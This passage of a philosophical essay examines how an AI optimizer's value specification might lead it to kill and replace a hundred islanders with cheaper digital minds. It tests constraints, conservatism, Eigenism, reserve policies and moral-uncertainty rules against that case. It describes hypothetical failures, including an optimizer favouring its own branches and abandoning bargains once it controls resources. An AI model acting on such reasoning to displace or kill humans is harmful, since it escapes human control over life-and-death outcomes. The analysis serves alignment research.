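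If a constraint gives way to large enough gains, the designers also have to define the threshold carefully. Suppose it gives way whenever killing would produce a net gain of more than 10,000 units. In the version where new minds need few resources, killing one islander gains 450 units, so the constraint forbids it. Killing all hundred gains 45,000, so the constraint permits it. A separate threshold for each death would avoid this, but it would have to be as high as the penalties in the table and, like them, would fail as minds came to need fewer resources.

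### Closing the valve

Even an absolute constraint against killing depends on how killing is defined. If the optimizer ended the islanders' lives by closing a valve, whether it killed them would depend partly on what else they could eat. A shopkeeper who retires doesn't kill her customers, because they can shop elsewhere, but a jailer who stops bringing food does kill his prisoner. An optimizer that runs every farm on the island is more like the jailer, but a rule that only forbids killing doesn't settle whether closing the valve counts.

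McMahan's constraint covers harm as well as killing, so it needs a baseline for measuring harm. If the baseline is how well off the optimizer could have made people, then refusing anyone a luxury is a harm. If the baseline is how well off they would have been had the optimizer never come to the island, then closing the valve harms people who used to grow their own food, but it may not harm their children, who might never have been born without the optimizer's larger harvests.

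The designers could instead give the optimizer a duty to feed everyone. An agent can usually obey a rule against killing by doing nothing, but it can't always fulfil a duty to provide something. Suppose a harvest fails and there is only enough food for ninety of a hundred people. Every option violates the duty, so the specification needs a way to rank violations. If it ranks them by the number of deaths, the optimizer feeds ninety. If it ranks them by total welfare, the optimizer lets all hundred starve and gives their resources to new minds.

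Small risks cause similar trouble. Suppose the farm machinery has a one in 10,000 chance of killing someone on any given day. If the constraint forbids any risk of killing, the optimizer has to shut down the farms. If it forbids only acts with a risk above one in 1,000, the farms can run, but the optimizer may also take a thousand separate risks of one in 1,000, which together have about a 63 per cent chance of killing someone. Applying the limit to the optimizer's whole plan would prevent this, but it would also forbid fifty years of ordinary farming, which has about an 84 per cent chance of causing a fatal accident.

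A better rule would compare plans. The optimizer could estimate the number of early deaths under the safest available plan and reject any plan that exceeds this number by more than a small margin. This rule would cover starvation as well as killing, and it would not weaken as new minds took fewer resources to create. But it would require the optimizer to devote a great deal of its resources to safety before it did anything else. An optimizer with the total view would also use the whole margin, replacing one islander if the rule allowed one extra death.

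### Whether the new life is a consequence of the killing

In *Against Animal Replaceability*, Miguel tries to separate utilitarianism from replacement without adding a constraint or changing the theory's account of value. He argues that a new life can count in favour of a killing only if it is a consequence of the killing. In 2017, someone shot a lynx that had escaped from an animal park in Wales. If another lynx had happened to be born there soon afterwards, its good life would not have justified the shooting, because the birth would not have depended on the shooting.

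Miguel then proposes the restriction that the consequences of a sequence of actions are not consequences of the individual actions in it. Replacing a killed animal also requires somebody to breed the new one and look after it, so the new animal's welfare results from the whole sequence and can't justify the killing. On the island, killing someone loses 50 units, and the ten new minds exist only if the optimizer goes on to build and run them. If Miguel is right, the killing is only a loss, even on the total view and however few resources the minds need.

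Miguel gives a reason for the restriction that is unrelated to replacement. Suppose you save a person's life, and a murderer has decided to kill somebody else if you succeed. Without the restriction, the murder could count as a consequence of the rescue and might make the rescue wrong. He finds it odd that another agent could change the moral status of your act so easily.

One objection is that pressing a single button might kill one animal and raise another. Miguel replies that setting up the machine was also an action, so the new life still results from a sequence of actions. Another objection is that a utilitarian could evaluate the whole sequence at once. Miguel concedes that this might permit replacement, but says its defenders would have to explain how the permissibility of a sequence depends on the permissibility of its parts, since one wrong act might make the whole sequence wrong.

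The second objection is more serious for an optimizer, because an optimizer chooses among outcomes and therefore among whole plans. If it considered each act separately, it could hardly run a farm. Sowing uses up seed, and there will be bread only if someone later harvests the grain and bakes it. If the bread doesn't count as a consequence of the sowing, then sowing is a small loss and the optimizer has no reason to do it, so the restriction that protects the islanders from replacement would also keep the optimizer from growing their food.

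### Separate goods and regret

In *Value Receptacles*, Chappell argues that utilitarians can value each person's welfare as a separate good, for that person's sake. He is answering the common charge that they value only the total and so treat people as replaceable. He illustrates the charge with Connie the Consequentialist, who has enough antivenom to save only one of two poisoned people. Total welfare will be the same whichever she saves, so she is as indifferent as if she were choosing between a $20 bill and two tens. Chappell agrees that Connie is making a deep moral mistake, but thinks utilitarians can avoid it. If they value each person's welfare separately, they can say that Connie should feel torn, because whichever person she saves, she loses something that the other's survival can't replace.

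The philosopher Seth Lazar objects that this attacks a straw man. In a passage quoted in Chappell's *Constitutive Instrumentality* (2018), he argues that total welfare is just everyone's welfare taken together, so anyone who values the total for its own sake already values each part for its own sake. An example in *Value Receptacles* suggests otherwise. Chappell is indifferent between a massage for his left foot and an equally pleasant one for his right, because he values the pleasure and doesn't care which foot it comes from. Someone could value total welfare in the same way, without caring whose welfare it was.

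Chappell says that a benefit to one person can outweigh a smaller harm to another without cancelling it, and that the harm remains regrettable even when we have most reason to accept it. An optimizer that accepted this view would have a hundred separate reasons to keep the islanders alive, and every death would be regrettable, but it would still replace them because this kind of regret doesn't change which option is best.

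Chappell also suggests that death is bad partly because it cuts short a person's plans and projects, and that this could outweigh the gain from replacing someone with a slightly happier person. This extra badness would have to be much greater to protect the islanders. In the cheap version, it would have to exceed 450 units per death, the same as the penalty for killing. Chappell leaves open whether we should prefer benefiting actual people to creating happier ones. That preference could protect the islanders, but treating people's welfare as separate goods doesn't require it.

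Chappell and Meissner compare a utilitarian to an art lover who smothers a fire with one painting to save five others. She may love each painting for its own sake and regret losing the one she sacrifices. But the five she saves already exist. If she instead burned a painting to make room for five that nobody had painted yet, we might doubt that she had loved it.

### Cohen's conservatism

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value", even when we could replace it with something of greater value. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, illustrate the idea with an imaginary case in which Michelangelo carves his *David* from a unique material, then realizes that he could destroy it and use the material for an even more beautiful statue of Eve. On Cohen's view, we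 should keep *David*. Someone who made the exchange would value the statue's beauty but not the statue itself, and so would miss what Cohen calls particular value. He distinguishes this from personal value, which a thing has because of its relation to someone, as a wedding dress does for the woman who wore it.

Unlike Chappell's account, Cohen's can change what the optimizer does. But the bias is not absolute, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Finding Oneself in the Other* also notes. According to Pugh and colleagues, Cohen accepts replacement if the gain is large enough, although we should still lament the loss. Suppose the bias allows replacement only when the gain is more than five times the loss. Replacing each islander with a single mind that was twice as happy would not be allowed, but the version with a tenfold gain would be. In this respect the bias is like a finite weight. It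 also protects new minds once they exist, since it gives the optimizer a reason not to delete them for a slightly better model.

Some philosophers trace the bias to other values. Pugh and colleagues think much of our reason to preserve *David* comes from its history. If Michelangelo had finished *Eve* this morning and wanted to destroy it this afternoon to make something better, we would mind less. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) argues that consequentialists can explain many of Cohen's cases by counting historical significance as valuable in itself. An optimizer could count it too, but could then weigh the islanders' history against the new minds' welfare. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, appeals instead to the pain of losing things we are attached to. That pain gives an optimizer little reason to spare the islanders if it can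 kill everyone who would feel it.

Nebel (2021) argues in *Conservatisms about the Valuable* that Cohen's principle covers too much. A pleasant sensation is valuable in itself, but we have no reason to prolong it if we could have a better one instead. Nebel also considers Samuel Scheffler's view that we have reason to preserve the valuable things we actually value. This seems too narrow, because we also have reason to preserve works of art and wild places that nobody appreciates. Scheffler's view would also give an optimizer no reason to keep the islanders if it had no attachment to them.

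Nebel proposes that if something is worth caring about for its own sake, we have reason to preserve it when and because this is good for it. The proposal covers people but not sensations. Nebel combines it with the claim that existing can't be better for anyone than never existing, so concern for the new minds' own good gives the optimizer no reason to create them. The islanders would then be safe however few resources new minds required, but only because the optimizer would have no reason at all to create them. If the specification also gave some value to new happiness because it makes the world better, enough new happiness could outweigh the reason to preserve the islanders.

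### Connection to one's own future

McMahan uses the time-relative interest account to explain why persons usually have such a strong interest in survival. On this account, the strength of someone's present interest in a future benefit depends on how good the benefit will be and how closely her present mind is connected to the mind that will enjoy it, through connections such as memories, desires and character. An adult normally has many such connections to her future self, while a newborn has hardly any beyond having the same mind.

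The account doesn't make the islanders harder to outweigh. Suppose an interest's strength is the benefit multiplied by the degree of connection, and an islander's connection to her future self falls steadily from 1 today to 0.5 in 50 years. Her interest in those years then has a strength of 37.5 instead of 50, and *K* would have to be above about 13 instead of 10 in the cheap version.

Newborns have much less protection. If a newborn's connection to its future self is 0.05, its interest in the next 50 years has a strength of 2.5. Even multiplied by a *K* of 100, this comes to 250, half the welfare of the ten new minds who could use its resources. McMahan also thinks that the strength of constraints depends on an individual's psychological capacities, and that newborns can be replaceable because their interests are weak and their moral status is low. A digital mind that began life with memories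 and plans would have a strong interest in survival from its first day. If its capacities exceeded a human's, the constraint against killing it might also be stronger than the constraint against killing a human.

### Eigenism

Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, extends the idea that connection comes in degrees from one person's future to other beings. An agent has an identity pattern, which includes its memories, values and relationships. Hendrycks proposes that it should rank outcomes by

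*S* = *c*₁ × *w*₁ + *c*₂ × *w*₂ + … + *c*ₙ × *w*ₙ

where each *w* is one being's welfare and each *c* is how much of the agent's pattern that being carries. If *c* is 1 for the agent and 0 for everyone else, the agent is an egoist. If *c* is the same for everyone, the agent is a utilitarian.

Hendrycks measures *c* with the Shapley value, a method from game theory that divides the credit for shared information among everyone who has it. If only two islanders remember a particular summer, each gets half the credit for the memory. The credit for knowing a common language is divided among all its speakers, so each gets very little. The values of *c* for everyone alive add up to 1.

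Hendrycks thinks public officials should use their community's pattern instead of their own. In his example, the mayor of Chicago should not sell the city's parks to pay for a computer that feels bliss thousands of times more intense than any human can, because the computer has no connection to the city. For the same reason, he objects to replacing humanity. New minds would share little with the existing community except generic knowledge, and no matter how many there were, they would have to divide the credit for it.

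In the island case, let *g* be the share of the islanders' common pattern that the new minds would carry. If the islanders live, they carry the whole pattern and each has a welfare of 1 a year, so the score is 1 a year. If the optimizer replaces them with minds that each have a welfare of *w* a year, the score is *g* × *w*, however many minds there are. So if each new mind also has a welfare of 1 a year, the islanders are safe as long as *g* is below 1, even if a billion minds could take their place. Under any of the finite weights, enough new minds would outweigh the islanders.

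Happier minds are a greater danger. In the better version, the optimizer replaces the islanders if *g* is above one half. If it runs a single very fast mind with a welfare of 1,000 a year, *g* need only be above one in a thousand. Hendrycks's result that adding huge numbers of strangers to a community lowers its score does not rule out such a replacement, because he assumes that the strangers are less happy than the existing members. If they are happier, the same formula gives a gain. The optimizer could also raise *g* by giving the new minds the islanders' diaries, customs and memories.

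In an appendix, Hendrycks suggests a stronger protection for people whom nobody could restore after their death. The formula would use the natural logarithm of their welfare, which falls without limit as welfare approaches zero, so no finite gain to others could make up for losing them. But his full version, which also covers negative welfare, uses the logarithm of *w* + 1, which is 0 when welfare *w* is 0. The death of an irreplaceable islander with a welfare of 1 a year then counts as a loss of only about 0.69 a year before the optimizer multiplies by *c*, while a fully replaceable mind with the same welfare counts for 1.

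The islanders' safety also depends on whose pattern the optimizer uses. Hendrycks hopes that AIs will build up long, private histories with particular people, so that harming those people would mean losing part of themselves. But an AI that used its own pattern might care more about its own descendants. Suppose the optimizer carries nine-tenths of its pattern, the islanders carry the other tenth, and they all have a welfare of 1 a year, for a score of 1. The optimizer then replaces the islanders with branches of itself that have a welfare of 2 a year. If the branches carry half of the pattern and the optimizer keeps four-tenths, the score rises to 1.4, even though the islanders' tenth is lost.

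People with no ties to the agent count for almost nothing. Hendrycks estimates that, for a typical person, a best friend has a *c* of 0.020 and a stranger in another country about 6 × 10⁻¹³, so the friend's welfare counts roughly 30 billion times as much. He calls these figures illustrative and adds that agents have further reasons not to harm strangers, such as the disapproval they would face. Disapproval would do little to deter an optimizer that controlled the island. It would have the least reason to spare people without ties to it, such as newborns, hermits and anyone who had never wanted to confide in a machine.

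## Reserved resources, moral uncertainty and incomplete rankings

Extra weights and constraints commit the designers to a view that some moral theories reject. Designers who can't settle which theory is right could reserve some resources for the islanders, have the optimizer weigh several theories by how likely each is to be true, or let it leave some outcomes unranked.

### Three policies

Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways to divide resources between humans and super-beneficiaries:

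- Policy A gives humans everything.
- Policy B gives super-beneficiaries everything.
- Policy C gives super-beneficiaries 99.99 per cent and humans 0.01 per cent.

For a total utilitarian, C is about 99.99 per cent as good as B. From an ordinary human point of view, C may be more than 90 per cent as good as A, because digital minds could make the world so rich that even a ten-thousandth of its wealth would be enormous.

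This compromise requires a large supply of resources. On the island, 0.01 per cent of the resources is 0.1 units a year, a hundredth of what one person needs. If the optimizer instead controlled 10 million units a year, the humans' share would be exactly the 1,000 units the islanders use. In the cheap version, policy B would then produce 500 million units of welfare over 50 years, and policy C would produce 499,955,000. An optimizer that simply maximizes the total would still prefer B, by 45,000 units.

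So the reserve needs another basis. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that C could hedge against moral error, reflect the range of people's moral views, or serve as a bargain between parties who might otherwise fight. Suppose the winner of a fight would impose A or B. People who value A at 1, C at 0.9 and B at 0 should settle for C unless their chance of winning is above 90 per cent. A total utilitarian should settle for C unless the chance of getting B is above 99.99 per cent. Both sides therefore have good reason to agree on C in advance. But once the optimizer controls the supply, it can be certain of getting B and no longer needs the bargain.

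A rule could require the optimizer to set aside 1,000 units a year for the islanders before maximizing total welfare. This would protect them no matter how efficient new minds became. A fixed amount is safer than a fixed share because, if the supply fell by half, 0.01 per cent of it would feed only fifty people.

### Keeping the promise

Under policy C, there would be almost 100,000 new minds for every islander. If each mind had a vote, democratic principles would give the new minds control of property rights and any payments to humans. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to preserve the arrangement and will design later generations to want the same. Every redesign would have to preserve that commitment. If each had a one in 1,000 chance of losing it, the commitment would more likely than not be gone after about 700 redesigns.

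The arrangement must also be fair to the new minds. Shulman and Bostrom judge this by asking whether we would accept similar measures among humans. If people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a reactor, states would probably limit births, perhaps by requiring parents to post a bond for each child's support. If people could copy themselves, they might have to share their vote with their copies. Similar limits on digital minds therefore need not be discriminatory. The reserve resembles the support that societies give to minorities with expensive needs, such as Shulman and Bostrom's examples of the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British Royal Family.

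Shulman and Bostrom find it harder to say whether designers may engineer the new minds to consent. Many people would object to genetically engineering children to respect their elders' privileges, even if it were safe, because it would bypass the children's own minds. Shulman and Bostrom point to two differences between the cases. Parents can leave a child's genes alone, but programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences. And an engineered child might have deeper inclinations that conflict with the engineered one, while a designer might be able to make a digital mind without that conflict.

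These differences may make the engineering permissible, but they don't make the minds' consent good evidence that the arrangement is fair. A designer could also make minds that gladly consented to deletion after a day's work. The small size of the reserve is a more convincing argument, since even minds not designed to accept it might agree to give up a ten-thousandth of the resources.

### Weighing theories by their probability

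An optimizer might also spare the islanders because it doubts the total view. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) defends a default rule for such doubts. For each option, the agent multiplies the value each theory gives it by the agent's credence in that theory (how probable it thinks the theory is) and adds up the results. It then chooses the option with the highest sum. *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology* (Greaves and Ord, 2017) works out what this rule implies for population views.

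Suppose the optimizer has credence *p* in the total view and puts the rest on a person-affecting view that counts only the islanders. In the cheap version, replacement gains 45,000 units on the total view and loses 5,000 on the other, so the optimizer replaces the islanders when

*p* × 45,000 > (1 − *p*) × 5,000

The two sides are equal when *p* is 10 per cent, or 5 per cent in the better version. If each new mind needed only a tenth as many resources, the figures would be 1 per cent and 0.5 per cent.

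The calculation assumes that the new minds certainly have welfare. If the optimizer doubts this too, it replaces the islanders in the cheap version whenever its credence in the total view, multiplied by the probability that the minds have welfare, exceeds one in ten. Probabilities of 40 per cent and 30 per cent would be enough, since their product is 12 per cent.

It also assumes that a unit of value on one theory equals a unit on the other. Greaves and Ord think this is natural here, because both theories give the same value to a benefit to an existing person and differ only in whose welfare counts. Some philosophers deny that such comparisons between theories are meaningful.

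On the person-affecting view, the case against replacement never exceeds 5,000 units, because the islanders have no more to lose. On the total view, the gain from replacement has no limit. So however low the optimizer's credence in the total view, enough new minds will outweigh the islanders' loss, and Greaves and Ord say that the total view "overpowers" its rival. They show that it also overpowers average and variable-value views in large enough populations. In one of their examples, people now alive could give up a tenth of their quality of life for a century to settle 100,000 planets. The case for settlement on the total view is then 100 million times as strong as the case against it on a person-affecting view, so a credence of about one in 100 million in the total view is enough to support settlement.

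The view that prevails under moral uncertainty may be a critical-level view. An optimizer that divides its credence equally between the total view and a critical level of 96 acts as if the critical level were 48. It keeps the islanders in the cheap version, where the threshold is 45, and replaces them in the better one. With ten times as many new minds, it would replace them in the cheap version too, because each new life, at 50, would still exceed 48.

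A theory is harder to outweigh if its objection to replacement grows with the number of new minds. Suppose each new mind has 0.2 units of frustrated desire a year. On the debit view, every extra mind then makes replacement worse. An optimizer that divides its credence between the debit view and the total view would need a credence of at least one in six in the total view to favor replacement, however many minds it could run. But it could remove this obstacle by designing minds with no frustrated desires. A theory that gave the islanders lexical priority would determine the choice at any credence above zero, which seems no more reasonable than letting the total view determine it at a credence of one in 100 million.

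Greaves and Ord accept that some readers will reject the rule because of results like these. They compare the worry to Pascal's Mugging, in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use secret powers to give you an astronomical reward. A decision rule is faulty if it lets any tiny chance of a large enough reward justify handing over the wallet. They reply that the total view is not so improbable, and that an honest enquirer should probably give it or similar views a credence of at least 1 per cent. They add that in their practical cases the total view overrules only mild preferences. That second reply doesn't cover the island case, where the rule would require the optimizer to kill a hundred people because of a theory it considers 99 per cent likely to be false.

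The rule also doesn't reliably produce a reserve. Shulman and Bostrom think it more plausible that an uncertain agent should set at least some resources aside for humans. But even with 10 million units a year, an optimizer following this rule would spare the islanders' 1,000 only if its credence in the total view were below one in ten.

### Giving theories an equal say

Designers could stop one theory from overpowering the others by putting them all on the same scale. One method sets the difference between the best and worst available options to 1 on every theory. If the only options are to keep or replace the islanders, the optimizer follows whichever view it finds more probable. If it has 60 per cent credence in the person-affecting view, it keeps them no matter how many new minds it could create.

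The method has a drawback: it ignores real differences in what is at stake. If creating a billion happy minds would give one islander a headache, the method gives the person-affecting view's objection the same weight as before.

The result can also depend on options that nobody would choose. Suppose the optimizer could torture the islanders before replacing them, so briefly and intensely that each of them had 450 units more suffering than pleasure. The person-affecting view's best and worst options would then be 50,000 units apart instead of 5,000, so the difference between keeping the islanders and replacing them without torture would count a tenth as much for that view on the common scale. In the version where replacement without torture produces 50,000 units of total welfare, adding torture would reduce the total to 5,000, the same as keeping the islanders, so the total view's scale would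 not change. The credence in the total view needed for replacement would fall from 50 per cent to about 9 per cent. Greaves and Ord note that one could scale the theories over a broader set of options, such as all possible ones, but such a set is hard to define precisely. If total welfare has no upper limit, there is also no best option to set the scale, which is one reason some philosophers prefer to equalize how widely each theory's values vary.

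### Parliaments and markets

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord 2021) develops an idea that Bostrom first suggested. The agent imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the agent's credence in it. The delegates bargain and then vote, believing that a lottery will give each option a chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. In fact the option with the most votes wins. Believing in the lottery gives even a large majority a reason to compromise.

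If the optimizer controls 10 million units a year, this works well for the islanders. With 60 delegates for the person-affecting view and 40 for the total view, each side fears losing the lottery, so both should accept something like policy C. No such compromise is possible on the original island, because the islanders need the whole supply. The delegates would vote 60 to 40 in the islanders' favour, but if the total view had 60 delegates and the person-affecting view had 40, the islanders would die.

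A parliament avoids a flaw in the simpler rule of following the single most probable theory. An optimizer might give 15 per cent credence to each of four versions of the person-affecting view and 40 per cent to the total view. Under the simpler rule, it would follow the total view despite being 60 per cent sure that replacement is wrong. In a parliament, the delegates for the four person-affecting versions would vote together against replacement.

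But parliaments can go round in circles. Imagine that the optimizer can keep the islanders, replace them or have them share the island with new minds, and that it gives a third of its credence to each of three theories. Listing each theory's best option first, they rank the options as follows:

- keep, share, replace
- share, replace, keep
- replace, keep, share

Two-thirds of the delegates prefer keeping to sharing, two-thirds prefer sharing to replacing, and two-thirds prefer replacing to keeping. What happens to the islanders could depend on which pair the delegates vote on last. Newberry and Ord think something like this is almost unavoidable for any approach that prevents improbable theories with high stakes from dominating. They admit a parliament needs many more rules than they provide.

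Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, use a market instead. Each theory gets a share of the agent's resources equal to the agent's credence in it and may trade with the others. They imagine Jane, who is torn equally between total utilitarianism and antinatalism. If each theory spent its half of her savings as it liked, one would pay for fertility treatment and the other for contraception, and the effects would cancel out. Both theories see some value in malaria nets, so they agree to spend everything on those. When two theories can gain from trade, they choose the option *a* with the highest value of

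[*C*₁(*a*) − *C*₁(*d*)] × [*C*₂(*a*) − *C*₂(*d*)]

Here *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the values the two theories assign to an option, and *d* is the outcome if there is no agreement. Multiplying one theory's values by a million multiplies every product by a million and leaves the choice unchanged, so a theory doesn't gain influence by assigning higher stakes.

With 10 million units a year, a credence of 0.01 per cent in the person-affecting view would give it a proportional share of 1,000 units, which equals the reserve in policy C. On the original island, a credence of 60 per cent would save sixty islanders, and 400 new minds would replace the other forty. Under a theory that forbids killing, replacing those forty would still be wrong, so the division would hardly count as a 60 per cent success. Kaczmarek and colleagues recognize this difficulty in a case where the only way to stop a runaway trolley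 is to push a man in front of it. Pushing him only part of the way, so that he loses his legs, would still violate his rights.

### Impossible rankings

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, objects that parliaments and exchange rates between theories don't escape a deeper problem. He relies on a theorem that Arrhenius proved in 2000. Any complete ranking of populations, he explains, must imply the Repugnant Conclusion, the Sadistic Conclusion or at least one of these:

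- An equal population can be worse than an unequal one of the same size with less welfare in total.
- A population can be worse than another of the same size even though everyone in it is happier.
- Adding a group of people who are worse off than the existing population can be bad, while adding a larger group who are even worse off would be better.
- No number of excellent new lives can make up for lowering one person's welfare from barely positive to slightly negative.

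Knutsson is less troubled by theorems of this kind because he disputes some of the conditions they set for a satisfactory theory, such as that good lives can make up for other people's suffering. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build any of the competing conclusions into a powerful AI when there is so little agreement about which to accept. He proposes that AI systems making high-stakes decisions use either a partial ordering, which leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked, or an uncertain ordering, which gives a probability that one outcome is better than another.

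He also proves how much must remain unranked. These theorems rely on a circle of outcomes in which each principle requires the next outcome to be better than, or at least as good as, the one before. If we leave only one pair unranked, the other principles still connect its two outcomes through the rest of the circle. Since betterness is transitive, those principles rank the pair, which is a contradiction. So at least two of the principles must fail.

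In the circle that comparativism produced on the island, sharing was better than keeping only the islanders, replacing them was better than sharing, and keeping them was better than replacing them. If the optimizer leaves only the last pair unranked, the first two judgments still imply that replacement is better than keeping the islanders. It has to give up a second judgment, and the theorem doesn't determine which. If it also stops ranking replacement against sharing, nothing ranks above replacement. If it instead gives up the first two judgments and retains the last, replacement still ranks below keeping the islanders.

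Eckersley shows that when the ordering is uncertain, at least one principle in a circle of *n* has a probability of 1/*n* or more of being false. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the principles, so their probabilities of being false must add up to at least 1. In the island's circle of three, the optimizer must give at least one of the judgments at least a one in three chance of being wrong.

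Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, proves another impossibility result that applies even to incomplete rankings. His principles require some populations to be at least as good as others, so an ordering that leaves them unranked violates the principles. To escape the theorem, a defender of partial orderings has to weaken the principles, for instance by requiring only that one population not be worse than another.

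### When neither outcome ranks higher

A partial ordering can use a range of critical levels and rank one outcome above another only if it is better at every level in the range. (Eckersley cites philosopher John Broome's related theory, on which the neutral level is vague.) With a range from 40 to 60, the optimizer can't rank keeping the islanders against replacing them in the cheap version, because replacement is better at 40 and worse at 60. In the better version, replacement is better at every level, so the optimizer replaces the islanders. The range would have to extend above 95 to prevent this.

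Where the options remain unranked, the islanders are safer than they would be in an exact tie, because one more happy mind would break a tie in favour of replacement but usually would not produce a ranking. Still, as with Hong's incomparable outcomes, the lack of a ranking gives the optimizer no reason to spare the islanders.

Eckersley suggests that an agent that cannot decide between options could do nothing, ask people, choose at random, look for a clearly better option, treat the options as equally good or do research to settle the matter. He considers none of these ideal. Choosing at random is especially dangerous because replacement is irreversible. An optimizer with a 1 per cent chance of replacing the islanders each year would have about a 40 per cent chance of doing so within 50 years. Research might protect them for a while, but it could eventually support the total view.

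If the optimizer is uncertain how to rank its options, it could choose the one most likely to be best only when that option's probability exceeds the next one's by a set margin, and otherwise ask for supervision. Suppose the required margin is 30 percentage points. If the optimizer assigns a 60 per cent probability to keeping the islanders being best and 40 per cent to replacing them, the lead is only 20 points, so it would ask.

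Eckersley conjectures, without proof, that powerful agents with uncertain objectives will not try to disempower others unless those others probably threaten a wide range of objectives. The islanders might fall under this exception, since they use the whole supply and almost any other project would need some of it.

Deferring to people requires a rule about whom to ask. The islanders would presumably choose to live, and the new minds can't vote because they don't exist yet. A rule that lets existing people decide favours the islanders almost as directly as a person-affecting view does, though it would also let them choose to be replaced. If the engineer's thousand minds were already running, they could outvote the islanders by ten to one.

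A rule to leave things as they are also adds a value, much like Cohen's bias towards what already exists. Like a rule against killing, it needs to specify whether the optimizer must keep feeding the islanders, because a partial ordering of outcomes does not determine that.
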